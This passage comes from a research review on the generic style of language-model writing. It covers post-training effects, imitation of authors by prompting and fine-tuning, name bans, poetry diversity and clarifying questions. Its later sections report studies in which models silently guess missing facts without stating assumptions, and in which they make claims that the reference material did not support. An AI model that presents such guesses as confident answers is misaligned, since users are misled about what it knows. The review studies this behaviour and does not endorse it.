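The researchers also tried to remove the style from the assistants. They calculated the difference between each assistant's average internal activity and its base model's, then suppressed activity in that direction while the assistant wrote. Pangram's detection rate fell by 73 to 98 percentage points for 8 of the 11 assistants, but by less than 6 points for OLMo-3 7B and Tulu 3 8B. Suppressing random directions didn't produce the large drops. The researchers had chosen where to intervene by looking for the lowest Pangram rate, but two other detectors also flagged fewer texts for every assistant.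 So in many models, post-training added much of what Pangram detects, and researchers can partly remove it.

*Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (Milička, Marklová and Cvrček, 2025) comes closest to measuring stylistic fidelity, because it compares each continuation with the rest of the same human text. Milička, Marklová and Cvrček scored texts on six dimensions of style, such as how narrative or how informational they are. The base version of Llama 3.1 405B did best. On average, its continuations differed from the human ones about as much as the two halves of a human text differ from each other. But they averaged the differences across texts, so a model that made one author too formal and another too casual could still score well. Temperature had no systematic effect on style.

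*Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models* (2025) links the overuse of certain words to human raters' preferences. Almost all the words that earlier studies identified as overused by AI were more common in post-trained Llama than in the base model, and people preferred texts with more of these words.

Post-training can also remove a habit. In *The Last Fingerprint* (2026), the base version of Llama 3.1 8B used four em dashes in about 8,200 words of essays, while the post-trained version used none in about 9,200. The base version also used headings, lists and similar formatting 28 times, compared with 5 for the post-trained version. Each version wrote only ten essays, but the result suggests that one developer's post-training can remove a habit that another's adds.

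### The essay prompt as the cause

In *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, Mahapatra (2026) argues that the AI voice doesn't come from post-training. Mahapatra counted 24 features, from semicolons and bullet points to "delve into" and "In conclusion", in texts by 13 models. Each model wrote 1,000 texts from 15 prompts, such as a request for a detailed analysis of remote work. A feature's amplification is its rate in these texts divided by its rate in a large collection of training text. Amplification was high even in base models. Llama 3.1 8B averaged 12.4 before post-training and 10.6 after.

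The proposed cause is *context shift*. Training data contains stories, forum posts, code and much else, but users mostly ask for explanations. A model that has learned perfectly how people write explanations will use more headings and lists than the training data does as a whole. If a feature $f$ occurs at a rate $r$ in explanatory texts and never anywhere else, and these texts make up a share $s$ of the data, the amplification is

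$$\frac{P(f \mid \text{explanation})}{P(f)} = \frac{r}{s\,r} = \frac{1}{s}$$

With a share of 2 percent, the model would use the feature at 50 times the average rate without any fault in its training.

Mahapatra adds that some features sustain themselves. A text that contains "1." will probably contain "2." If 2 percent of ordinary sentences lead into a list, and each list item has a 90 percent chance of leading to another, then about 17 percent of the text will be list items. If that chance is only 50 percent, the figure is about 4 percent.

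This explains well why a model asked for an essay doesn't write like the average web page, but not why it would write differently from a person asked for the same essay. A human essayist would also score 50 in the first example, and lists written by people also tend to continue once started. To measure overuse, Mahapatra would need human essays written from the same prompts. Some of the effects may also come from the sampling temperature of 0.7. If a model gives a semicolon a 10 percent chance and a full stop 90 percent, this setting cuts the semicolon's chance to about 4 percent, which may partly explain why semicolons were so rare.

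The claim that post-training makes no difference rests on four pairs of models:

| Model | Average ratio, base | Average ratio, post-trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 1B | 8.1 | 104.6 | +1,194% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.0 | 10.9 | +174% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12.4 | 10.6 | −14% |
| Mistral 7B | 2.9 | 7.0 | +138% |

None of the changes was statistically significant (p-values from 0.26 to 0.89), and Mahapatra takes this as evidence that post-training doesn't worsen the excess. But the ratio more than doubled in three of the four pairs, and four pairs are too few to rule out an effect. Even if the ratio had risen in all four, a simple test that counts rises and falls would give a p-value of 0.125, above the usual threshold of 0.05. The tests within each pair are also weak, because they compare 24 features whose ratios range from zero to the thousands, which is enough scatter to hide a large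 difference.

The individual pairs also have problems. The Mistral comparison uses version 0.3 of the base model but version 0.2 of the assistant. In the OLMo assistant, headings alone account for about five sixths of the average ratio, with an amplification of almost 2,100. But Mahapatra compared OLMo with Dolma, a collection in which headings are about 800 times rarer than in the Pile, the collection used for most other models. Against the Pile, their ratio would be about 2.6. The largest increase in the table is therefore poor evidence that post-training has an effect, though the lack of significance is also poor evidence that it has none.

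### What remains of the disagreement

Mahapatra's comparison of base models and assistants concerns overuse, so it doesn't contradict the evidence that post-training reduces output diversity. A base model could put headings in every essay and still choose many different foods when repeatedly asked to think of one.

The conflict with Reinhart and colleagues is more direct, because they also measured overuse and found little of it in base models. But the two studies used different prompts. Mahapatra's all called for expository essays, while Reinhart and colleagues used openings from many genres. If context shift fully explained the essay voice, a model continuing a television script should lose it. The base models largely did write like the human authors, but the assistants kept their dense, noun-heavy style. Context shift can therefore explain much of the excess in base models but not the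 assistants' failure to adapt.

Context still affects a model's style after post-training. Milička and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo continue texts after giving it either a short instruction or ChatGPT's long system prompt from late 2023. With the long prompt, its style was closer to that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o than to its own style with the short instruction. Telling a model that it is ChatGPT may evoke the assistant's voice even when the task is to continue a novel.

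Some evidence suggests that recent base models learn the voice from earlier assistants' text. Llama 3.1 8B's base version used "delve into" at 178 times its rate in the Pile, a dataset that predates ChatGPT. On the same prompts, Pythia 410M, a much smaller base model trained on the Pile, had an average ratio of only 1.13 across all features. Mahapatra also trained small models on part of the Pile, and the two with published counts for each feature never used "delve into". Size could explain the difference, since a small model may not recognise that a prompt calls for an essay. But Milička and colleagues warn that newer base models may have trained on text by other language models. They suggest that OpenAI's older base model davinci-002 is free of such text, and it did especially well on a dimension of style where most newer models failed.

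If that is what happened, a base model's voice would come directly from its pretraining data and indirectly from the post-training of earlier models. Researchers could test this by training two base models of the same size, one on text from before ChatGPT and one on recent text, and comparing their essays with human essays on the same topics.

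## How far prompting can change the voice

Most users can't retrain a model, so the prompt is their main way to change its default voice. They can forbid a habit, name a style, describe it in detail, or include samples of an author's work. Prompts that give more information about the style tend to bring the output closer to it. In a test with expert readers, however, models given a detailed description and 20 samples still did worse than human imitators. A model did better than the humans only after it was fine-tuned on each author's books.

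### Banning a favourite name

In *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*, Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) tested whether a model that can't use a favourite character name, such as Elara, settles on another, as Claude did with typefaces. They had 20 models write nearly 45,000 stories in English, Spanish, French and German. The models included Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GPT-5.4 Nano and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, which are less capable than the best models of late 2026. In one condition, they listed each model's own 20 most frequent names in the prompt and told it not to use them.

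The researchers measured repetition as the chance that two characters picked at random from a model's stories have the same name. If $c_i$ of the $N$ characters have name $i$, this chance is

$$\frac{\sum_i c_i(c_i-1)}{N(N-1)}$$

For example, if 20 of 100 characters are named Elara and the others all have different names, the chance that two characters picked at random share a name is 3.8 percent. The table separates matches on names that made up at least 2 percent of a model's characters under an ordinary prompt ("old favourites") from matches on all other names. The last column shows how many of the names in English stories appear in the US register of given names.

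| Method | Matches on old favourites | Matches on other names | Real names |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 7.0% | 0.3% | 52% |
| Ban on 20 names | 0.2% | 1.4% | 20% |
| Reviewer requests changes to overused names | 0.2% | 0.8% | 38% |
| Program counts names and rejects repeats | 0.0% | 0.4% | 44% |

The ban cut total repetition from 7.3 to 1.6 percent, although new favourites appeared. Gemma 3 27B, for example, used "Hemlock" 44 times. Mozo Quesada and colleagues compare this to squeezing a balloon and conclude that lists don't remove the repetition, but the new favourites replaced only about a sixth of what the ban had removed.

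The new favourites may just be the names that were already next most common. If the banned names had belonged to 55 percent of characters, and the model kept the relative odds of all the others, each remaining name would become about 2.2 times as common. Matches among them would rise by the square of that, or about fivefold, which is close to the rise in the table.

Llama 3.3 70B, which the averages for matches leave out, responded differently to the ban. It used proper names in only 12 percent of its stories under an ordinary prompt. With the ban, it named far more characters, including 78 called Zorvath and 73 called Zephyrine, and repetition rose from 2.8 to 8.1 percent. Mentioning names in the prompt apparently made the model more likely to use them.

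A general instruction to avoid clichéd names didn't reduce repetition. Repetition rose in 13 of the 20 models, although the average increase was small enough to be due to chance. Having a model reason before answering didn't reduce repetition either, in any of the four model families where the comparison was possible.

The most effective method used an ordinary program to choose characters' names. The model wrote a story with blanks for the names and proposed five sets of names with probabilities, as in verbalized sampling. The program counted how often names had already appeared and chose a set without any that had appeared too often. Most of the benefit came from the proposals, since the procedure reduced repetition by 89 percent without the count and by 95 percent with it. The method's lead over the reviewer nearly disappears if only first names are compared (1.00 against 1.08 percent),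 because it produced many more full names and the main measure treats Kaelen Voss and Kaelen Thorne as different.

Three people compared pairs of stories without knowing which method had produced each one, and showed no significant preference between the program's stories and the ordinary ones. The test had only 44 pairs in total, but the result isn't surprising, because a reader can't tell from a single story that other stories would reuse a name such as Elara.

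None of the methods noticeably changed the variety of word pairs in the stories, so there is little sign that they affected the rest of the prose. Names are also unusually easy to ban because each is a single word that a program can find, whereas a habit such as ending every paragraph with a neat contrast has no fixed wording to search for.

### Asking for a haiku or a couplet

Naming a form directs a model more than a ban does, because it specifies what to write rather than what to avoid. In *Language Models are Lazy Poets*, Matthews and Hamilton (2026) combined 15 poetic forms with 248 topics and had 19 models turn each combination into a prompt. Sixteen open models with 3 to 32 billion parameters, from families including Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Ministral 3, then wrote 1.1 million poems.

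The researchers calculated the share of distinct content words that two poems of the same form and topic have in common. This share averaged 0.159 for haiku and 0.082 for couplets, with the other forms in between. If each poem had ten such words, two haiku would share about 2.7 and two couplets about 1.5. A haiku about prison by OLMo 3.1 32B opened with "Cold stone walls confine", and one by Llama 3.2 3B opened with "Cold steel walls confine". Some of this overlap comes from the shared topic, but how much is unknown because there were no human poems written from the same prompts for comparison.

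Stock words are better evidence of a persistent voice, because they recur across all the forms and topics. Every model used "light" in more than 40 percent of its poems. Other words and phrases were common in only one model family. "Plea" appeared in 26 to 53 percent of each Gemma model's poems, but in no more than 2 percent of any other model's. The Ministral models opened 16.8 percent of their poems with "in twilight's hush".

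Matthews and Hamilton call the models lazy because they can do more than they usually do. Each model rhymed at least 3,794 different words, yet the most common 1 percent of its rhyming pairs accounted for 31 to 50 percent of all uses. In 1,442 published human poems, the figure was 12 percent. The collections' different sizes probably exaggerate this gap. A larger collection contains more rare pairs, so its top 1 percent includes more pairs (for example, 100 out of 10,000 compared with 20 out of 2,000).

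The paper concludes that models approach human diversity when prompts are especially rare or unusual, and advises users to ask for something unusual. The difference between forms partly supports this advice. But the comparison with human poems combines all forms and topics, so it doesn't show how people and models would differ on an unusual prompt.

### Whether a style label changes the irregularity

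In the essay for Pangram, Stech argues that naming a voice without describing it, with a label such as "in the style of a 1920s detective novel", changes a model's typical output but doesn't make its outputs more varied. The result, which Stech calls a caricature, has the target's vocabulary and typical sentence structure but lacks the fragments and tangled sentences an author uses to break the pattern.

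A simplified example with invented numbers shows how much this could matter. Suppose an author's sentences average 12 words with a standard deviation of 9, while a model's average 20 words with a standard deviation of 5. If both follow a bell curve, the KL divergence from the author $P$ to the model $Q$, in nats per sentence, is

$$D(P\,\|\,Q) = \ln\frac{\sigma_Q}{\sigma_P} + \frac{\sigma_P^2 + (\mu_P-\mu_Q)^2}{2\sigma_Q^2} - \frac{1}{2}$$

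where $\mu$ is the average and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. This comes to 1.81 nats. If a style label moves the model's average to 12 words but leaves its standard deviation at 5, the divergence falls to 0.53 nats. The label would then remove about 70 percent of the difference, and the missing irregularity would account for the rest.

Stech gives no measurements and mixes up variety between a model's outputs with variety within each one. Post-training narrows the range of texts a model writes from one prompt, but it doesn't necessarily make each text smoother, since a model could write the same jagged paragraph every time.

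Several studies find that models write more evenly than people. *Detecting and Guiding LLM-Generated Korean Poetry with Interpretable Form-level Features* (2026) found that most of the models' poems had more uniform line lengths than human poems and reused a smaller set of line endings. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) found that people use a wider variety of phrases than models, though it notes that deliberate repetition can also be good style. Li and colleagues found that a model moved between topics more evenly than human storytellers, even when its prompt included most of a story.

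Cao, Go and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Flattening in LLM-Generated Text*, studied how writing changes over several years. They collected 6,086 texts by 412 academics, bloggers and journalists, and had GPT-4o mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a DeepSeek model write a text to match each one in topic and length. Some prompts also assigned a persona, and some added one or two human examples. For 75 to 85 percent of the writers, depending on the model, the human texts changed more in content from year to year than the model's did. But the models' vocabulary changed more than the human vocabulary for 67 to 80 percent of writers.

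Models are therefore not smoother in every respect. The comparison also favours people, because their lives changed over those years and the models had no such experience to draw on. Giving the models summaries of their own earlier texts made little difference.

None of these results shows how a style label affects the irregularity within a text. A direct test would compare the spread of sentence lengths in an author's books, in a model's default prose, and in the model's imitation of that author. It should also compare the order of the lengths, since shuffling the sentences would destroy the author's rhythm without changing the spread.

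French rewritings offer some evidence that models can capture more of an author's style than a few tropes. *Measuring Embedding Sensitivity to Authorial Style in French* (2026) found that Mistral's model preserved Proust's broad stylistic profile and that GPT best preserved Céline's spoken style. But a second check focused on surface features ranked the models somewhat differently. Proust and Céline are also famous, so the models could have learned their styles in pre-training.

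### Samples from ordinary writers

A model needs writing samples to imitate a writer it doesn't know. In *Catch Me If You Can?*, Wang, Tripto and colleagues (2025) tested how much samples help, using news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 people. They gave a model a summary of one text, either alone or with five other texts by the same author, and had it write a new version. They then used a program trained to recognise authorship to check whether the new version and the original matched as the work of one person. The table shows how often the program matched them, as a range across GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 27B.

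| Type of text | No samples | Five samples |
|---|---|---|
| News | 93–94% | 95–97% |
| Emails | 85–86% | 96–97% |
| Forum posts | 49–57% | 56–66% |
| Blogs | 8–10% | 17–21% |

The high scores for news are weak evidence about style. Even without samples, the program attributed more than 93 percent of the versions to the right journalist, so it was probably relying on the content, which the summary had supplied. The improvement from samples is more informative. Samples raised the score by about 11 percentage points for emails and 6 to 13 for forum posts. They roughly doubled the score for blogs, but it stayed low.

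Increasing the number of writing samples from two to ten changed scores very little, even for blogs, where there was plenty of room for improvement. If the models' only problem had been a lack of information about the author, five times as many samples should have made a clearer difference. Choosing samples on the same topic as the new text made the imitation worse by most measures, perhaps because a narrower selection shows less of an author's range.

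Adding the opening of the original text, up to 50 words, to the prompt raised the share of continuations that the detector GPTZero classified as human from 9 to 22 percent for blog posts and from 37 to 47 percent for emails. All these tests used a temperature of 0, which favours the most probable wording, so ordinary sampling might produce somewhat better imitations.

Gupta and Ishihara (2026), in *How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?*, repeated the exercise with newer models: GPT 5.2, GPT 5.2 Pro, Claude Opus, Gemini 3 Pro, DeepSeek 3.2 and Grok 4.1 Fast. They chose 100 Amazon reviewers with a consistent style and gave the models samples of their reviews. One prompt contained minimal instructions, and the other explained which features of style to imitate. They measured the distance between reviews using embeddings designed to recognise authors. Two reviews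 by the same person were 0.20 apart on average, and two by different people were 0.37 apart. To count as successful, an imitation had to come within about 0.26 of its target.

Most of the models struggled to imitate the reviewers. Their imitations generally stayed in a separate region from the human reviews, and a classifier could use the differences to identify which model had written a text. Gemini 3 Pro came closest, but it copied sentences and phrases from the samples far more than the reviewers repeated themselves. Like the cues in the advertising experiment, samples can raise a similarity score because parts of them reappear in the output. The models did better with reviewers whose samples were especially consistent, but a distinctive style didn't reliably make a reviewer easier or harder to imitate.

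For Claude Fable, one of the leading models of late 2026, the evidence is mostly anecdotal. Gwern's *‘AI mode collapse’ directory* lists artifex0's test of how closely models like Fable copy the blogger Scott Alexander's style, with the verdict "Not Very". It also lists lsusr's post *I Finally Got ChatGPT to Sound like Me*, but gives no methods or numbers for either.

The novelist Robin Sloan, in *fable is good*, reports that Fable can match even a very unusual programming style but not Sloan's prose. Sloan thinks this is beyond such models, because a paragraph of prose involves far more choices than a piece of code and reflects the writer's whole history. *Experiments With Fable’s Fiction* describes giving Fable every short story its author had written and asking for another in the same style. The result opens with a comic monologue by someone whose job is to complain for a Ministry. This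 is very different from Elara and her cold bed, but only someone who knows the author's stories could judge how closely it resembles them.

Samples may also fail to convey what a person would choose to say. The newsletter Platformer built a bot with Claude to stand in for its editor, Casey Newton, and gave it hundreds of his messages. According to Platformer's *replacing casey with claude*, the bot still had a different temperament from Newton's and was prudish about mocking people. About 70 percent of its comments on drafts were off the mark, compared with about 5 percent of Newton's. These figures are one colleague's estimate, but they fit the idea that the Assistant's character persists even when the model imitates someone else's style.

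### Twenty samples against an author's complete works

Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025), in *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, tested a much fuller prompt than most users would write. They chose 50 acclaimed authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood. For each author, the prompt contained 20 excerpts, a description of the author's style written by doctoral students in literature, and detailed instructions on the content of a new passage of up to 450 words. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and 28 writers from leading American creative writing programmes received this prompt. The writers had as much time as they wanted.

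The researchers also used supervised fine-tuning to train a separate version of GPT-4o on the complete works of each of 30 living authors from the study. They split the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each, and trained each model to produce the original passage from the description and the author's name. They excluded the passages used in the test from the training data.

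Readers saw a human passage and an AI passage without knowing which was which. The 28 writers judged each other's work, and 516 college-educated people served as general readers. The table shows how often readers chose the AI passage.

| Readers and question | Prompted | Fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Experts, closer to the author's style | 29% | 74% |
| Experts, better written | 27% | 58% |
| General readers, closer to the author's style | 51% | 80% |
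| General readers, better written | 57% | 70% |

Chakrabarty and colleagues report these results as odds ratios, which make the differences look larger. Their ratio compares the odds of choosing the AI passage with the odds of choosing the human one, so it is the square of the ordinary odds. The 74 percent in the table, for example, corresponds to

$$\left(\frac{0.74}{0.26}\right)^2 \approx 8.1$$

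which matches their published ratio of 8.16 apart from rounding. They describe the experts' preference for human writing over prompted AI as six- to eightfold, but the experts chose the human passage only about two and a half times as often.

Fine-tuning also made the text much harder to detect as AI-written. Pangram, an AI detector, flagged 97 percent of the prompted passages and 3 percent of the fine-tuned ones. With prompted passages, experts were less likely to choose a text if Pangram rated it more likely to be AI-written. Clichés explained about 16 percent of this link, but no significant part of it after fine-tuning.

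The differences in authors and models between the two conditions don't explain the result. When the researchers compared the conditions author by author, fine-tuning made readers more likely to choose the AI passage on style for 29 of the 30 authors, by a median of 34 percentage points. The median gain on quality was smaller, at 13 points. But each fine-tuned model contributed only one passage, so the figure for any single author is uncertain.

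It is less clear why fine-tuning worked so much better. The fine-tuned models were trained on far more of each author's writing than the 20 excerpts in the prompt, about 0.9 to 11 million tokens judging by the training costs. The amount of training text made no difference among the 30 authors, but even the smallest collection was much larger than the prompt. To separate the effect of more text from that of training, researchers could fine-tune a model on just the 20 excerpts, or put several whole books in the prompt.

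Missing information in the prompt can't fully explain the gap between the models and the human writers. Both worked from the same prompt, and expert readers usually preferred the writers' imitations, so the prompt contained enough for a skilled writer to do better than these models did. Some of the writers may have known the imitated authors' books, but the models had probably learned from many of the same books in pre-training. The experts had all attended creative writing programmes, so they may have favoured the kind of prose those programmes teach.

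General readers saw no difference in style between the prompted passages and the human ones. They rarely agreed with one another, so this doesn't mean the imitations were perfect, but a prompt of this kind may already be good enough for writing aimed at a general audience. Few users write such a prompt. Someone who types "in the style of Margaret Atwood" leaves out the description and all the samples, so a disappointing result doesn't show what the model could do with them. The models in this test are also about two years old, and newer ones may use the same prompt better.

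Fine-tuning can also produce a generic voice if the training text is too broad. The blogger nostalgebraist trained a bot on a growing collection of Tumblr posts, of which nostalgebraist's own blog was a tiny part. The bot's posts became more like generic Tumblr posts, even when the prompt included nostalgebraist's username. A final round of training on nostalgebraist's blog alone brought the voice closer to nostalgebraist's, but still not very close. The bot used much weaker models than GPT-4o, and nostalgebraist judged the results from personal impression.

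### Drift in long texts

A model that matches a voice for one page may not keep it up for a whole chapter. Stech claims that long samples in the prompt help slightly, but that the model drifts back to its default as the context grows. The essay attributes this drift to the model's weakening attention to the samples, but gives no measurements of this either.

Short excerpts can't show whether a model keeps a requested voice through a long text. Suppose a model starts in the requested voice and, at each sentence, has a 0.5 percent chance of slipping into its default voice or, if it has already slipped, a 0.25 percent chance of returning. The chance that it is writing in the default voice is 11 percent after 25 sentences, roughly the length of the passages in Chakrabarty and colleagues' test, and 67 percent after 1,000. A proper test would measure how far the style is from the author's at regular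 intervals through a long text. It would also need to measure the author's own books this way, since human writers' style varies too.

If drift does occur, users could repeat the samples before each new section. Stech also mentions the possibility of steering the model's internal activity while it writes. Anand and colleagues' experiment supports part of this idea, since suppressing one direction of activity made most of their assistants' texts much harder to detect as AI-written. But removing the default voice doesn't give the model a particular writer's voice, so the writer would still have to supply samples. The method also requires access to the model's internal activity, which users of commercial chatbots don't have.

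## Whether a model must fill the gap silently

A chatbot asked for a blog post about sleep has the same options as a freelance writer. It can ask who the readers are, send a draft with a note that it assumes tired parents, offer several openings, or send an outline and wait. The popular explanation, that a short prompt forces a model to make the missing choices itself, leaves out these options. In most tests, models usually make those choices without comment, but the habit varies between models and an instruction can change it. Most of this research concerns facts and code, because researchers can check whether a guess about them was right.

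### Asking, admitting a guess, or guessing silently

In *Wrong with Confidence*, Sadi, Tasin and colleagues (2026) took 142 factual questions and removed the person or thing that each one was about. For example, a question about Geronimo became "Of which tribe was this chief?" They gave the questions to five open models, including Gemma 4 31B and gpt-oss-120b. In 239 of the 710 replies, the models asked for the missing information or declined to answer. Only 27 of the other 471 replies stated an assumption or noted that something was missing. In the remaining 444 replies, about 63 percent of the total, the models guessed silently.

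A reader couldn't tell from the tone of an answer that the model was guessing. Wrong answers contained a hedge such as "I think" 27 percent of the time when the question was incomplete and 22 percent when it was complete, a difference that could be due to chance. However, the instruction to answer "accurately and concisely" may have discouraged the models from asking questions.

Older models asked for clarification even less often. In *Knowing but Not Showing*, Su and Cardie (2026) tested ten models, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on questions such as "Who played Annie?", which has a different answer for each film version. When asked whether such a question was ambiguous, most models correctly said yes, often 60 to 80 percent of the time. When simply given the question, none asked for clarification in more than about 5 percent of cases. Su and Cardie conclude that models recognise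 ambiguity but don't act on it. However, most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so the 60 to 80 percent figure overstates how well they recognised ambiguity.

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 models on six behaviours that help users stay in control, including asking clarifying questions when a request lacks crucial information. Scores were low to moderate overall and varied substantially between developers and behaviours. A reply that asked questions still lost 4 of 10 points if they missed the most important unknown.

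Some later models ask much more readily, depending on the task. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) deleted details from long tasks and gave models a tool for asking a simulated user about them. GPT-5.2 asked in 97 percent of attempts at tasks that involved choosing and using software tools, and in 81 percent of attempts at repairing code. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 73 and 11 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in 50 and 0 percent. Some of the difference between the two kinds of task is reasonable, because models could succeed without the missing detail more often when repairing code.

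Pu and colleagues also noticed that vague wording can be worse than none. A phrase such as "an appropriate color" often led models to make a confident but wrong assumption, whereas deleting the detail could make the gap easier to notice. Similarly, a prompt that asks for "a suitable tone" might make a model less likely to ask about tone than a prompt that doesn't mention it, but they didn't test prose.

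### Ten programs with the same guess

Running a prompt several times and comparing the results often fails to reveal a silent guess, because the model may make the same guess each time. In the coding test from *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, ten programs for the same vague task often behaved identically. One task asked for the maximum value in a list that mixed numbers and words. Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently wrote programs that returned the largest number of any kind, but the task's author wanted the largest whole number. Even with 25 programs per task, the programs showed no variation on 24 to 62 percent of the vague tasks in one benchmark.

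Identical programs can all be right, but in this benchmark they were all wrong on 23 to 55 percent of the vague tasks, compared with 10 to 11 percent of the original ones.

This is a problem for systems that ask a question only when their own drafts disagree. In a simulation with GPT-4.1 mini, such questions raised the share of correct programs on one set of tasks from 36 to 51 percent. But the system never asked about a task if all its drafts had made the same mistake. Comparing drafts would also miss a default voice, because if ten drafts of a blog post are all equally cheerful, the system has no reason to ask about tone. The early commitment to a topic that Asvin G. and Lindsey found could also hide a choice of subject.

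### One added sentence

In *When the Knowledge Runs Out*, Mohammadi (2026) tested whether an instruction could stop models from filling gaps. In one case, a student asks whether an overseas degree qualifies for a course, what English score the course requires, and whether a 70 percent average is enough. The model receives reference material that may cover only one or two of these points. One version of the prompt added a sentence telling the model to answer only from the material and to say when the material didn't cover part of the question.

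The table shows how often models made a claim about a point the material didn't cover. Mohammadi had two models judge the same answers, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 was the stricter judge.

| Model | Judge | Without the sentence | With the sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 71% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90% | 6% |
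| Llama 3.1 8B | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93% | 9% |

This pilot had only 30 cases, but the effect is too large to depend on the judge. It shows that these models filled the gaps by default, not because they had to. The instruction had a small drawback for Llama, which also withheld 7 percent of the answers that the material did contain. The instruction also didn't stop subtler additions. For example, one model turned the material's "many job sites prohibit bots" into a flat "No".

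### Details that mislead

Filling the gaps in a prompt doesn't always help. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (Akli, Cordy and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models, including GPT-5 mini and Claude Sonnet 4, on programming tasks before and after removing one requirement. The removal lowered the share of correct programs by an average of 11.8 percentage points on HumanEval, whose task descriptions are short, but by only 0.9 points on LiveCodeBench, whose descriptions repeat much of the information in examples and format rules. Some LiveCodeBench programs that had been wrong became right.

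One of these tasks asks for the shortest trip that visits every city in a road network without loops. The traveller doesn't have to return to the start, so the answer is twice the total length of the roads minus the longest path between two cities. In the sample network this is $2 \times 9 - 7 = 11$. The model subtracted the longest single road instead and got $2 \times 9 - 4 = 14$. When the researchers deleted a line that limited each road's length to a billion, the model used the correct formula. They think the limit, together with a warning about large numbers, triggered a memorised solution that didn't fit the problem.

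The explanation is plausible for this task, but the evidence for a general pattern is weak. Akli and colleagues cite the fact that when they removed a requirement, 27 LiveCodeBench tasks improved in at least two models. However, the ten models had 294 improvements in total across 1,055 tasks. If each model's improvements had fallen on tasks at random, about 31 tasks would have improved in at least two models. When the researchers made the wording vaguer instead, 69 tasks improved in at least two models, compared with about 58 expected by chance.

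Details in prompts for prose can also be unhelpful, as when the list of banned names made Llama 3.3 70B's stories more repetitive. Asking for an "engaging" post might trigger stock phrases that a plainer request wouldn't. Researchers could test this by deleting such words one at a time and measuring how the style of the output changes.

### A missing tone is not a missing fact

A model that doesn't know the required English score can leave it out, but it can't write a paragraph without a tone, so an instruction like Mohammadi's has no exact equivalent for voice. The model could write less, such as an outline or a sample paragraph. Otherwise, it has to ask, state what it chose, or offer alternatives.

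Tone also has no single correct answer, and a user may not know which tone they want until they see it. In that case, several short samples may be more useful than a question. If a model asks the user to choose from four tones, the answer provides at most 2 bits of information, and all four may be wrong. An open question lets the user name a voice the model wouldn't have suggested, such as that of a ship's log.

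Two findings do carry over. A model can get information from the user that the prompt lacks, and instructions or training may change its habit of answering immediately. Neither finding shows that its prose would then sound less generic.

### Asking about tone before writing

In its Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, OpenAI (2025) wants them to consider which actions depend on assumptions about the user's intent, and to ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". thezvi's *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0* lists "State assumptions, and ask clarifying questions when appropriate" among the spec's guidelines. These texts don't explain how OpenAI trains models to meet this aim. TechRadar's *Anthropic claims half of its AI agent tool calls* reports that Claude asks about twice as many questions on complex tasks as on simple ones.

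In *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026) trained the small model Qwen3 8B to choose between asking a question, writing a draft and submitting its last draft. Before showing a draft, the model predicts the user's reply and revises the draft if the predicted reply is a complaint. A larger model played the user. For writing tasks, this larger model had information about an existing article that the draft should match in content and style, but its opening request left much of that information out.

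The untrained model drafted immediately in every writing conversation, even though its instructions mentioned asking about tone and length. After training, questions made up 33 percent of its actions on writing tasks, compared with 3 percent on coding and none on mathematics. In one printed example, the trained model asks about tone, drafts a text, predicts that the user will find a section on the character Ultron weak, and fixes that section before showing the draft. The user accepts this first version.

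It is less clear how much the questions improved the writing. Zeng and colleagues scored each text by its word overlap with the hidden article. The untrained model scored 13.7, a version with ordinary reinforcement learning scored 17.9, and the full method scored 19.1. The version with ordinary training always stopped at its first draft, so nearly four fifths of the improvement required no exchange with the user. The full method also added revision, which may account for part of the rest. As in the advertising experiment, word overlap with a hidden original is a poor measure of tone. When the researchers encouraged the model to ask more questions, its scores fell on all three kinds of task.

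*Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) applied similar training to image requests, which also leave many matters of taste open. A user who asks for a picture of a family having breakfast hasn't said what the family is eating, and a model could ask countless questions like that. The researchers used very detailed image descriptions to simulate users who knew exactly what they wanted. The model learned to ask more useful questions, and the improvement carried over to real users.

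Writing tools can also be designed to ask questions. *StepWrite* (2025) describes a tool for dictated text that asks one question at a time before it drafts, and adjusts how much detail it requests based on how formal the text is. *Teaching Language Models To Gather Information Proactively* (2025) instructs a model to ask about an unclear writing task "only if it helps with the writing".

Without such a design, a model may not ask about form until it is well into the work. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 of 100 workplace sessions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23. Claude's questions included "Could you clarify what format you'd like the output in?" But 72 percent of first questions came between a quarter and halfway through the work.

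### The cost of a question

Questions take time to answer, and many users would rather have a draft at once. In the earlier example, 60 percent of the people who type a prompt want a friendly advice column and the rest want other styles. Let a satisfied user be worth 1, let $c$ be the cost of answering a question, and let $d$ be the cost of reading an unwanted draft and correcting it. The average results are

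$$\text{ask first: } 1 - c \qquad\qquad \text{draft and state the assumption: } 1 - 0.4d$$

Stating the assumption is better if $d$ is less than $2.5c$. That is likely for a short email, which takes seconds to read, but not for a long chapter. A draft that doesn't state the assumption works as well only if the other 40 percent realise they could have had something else.

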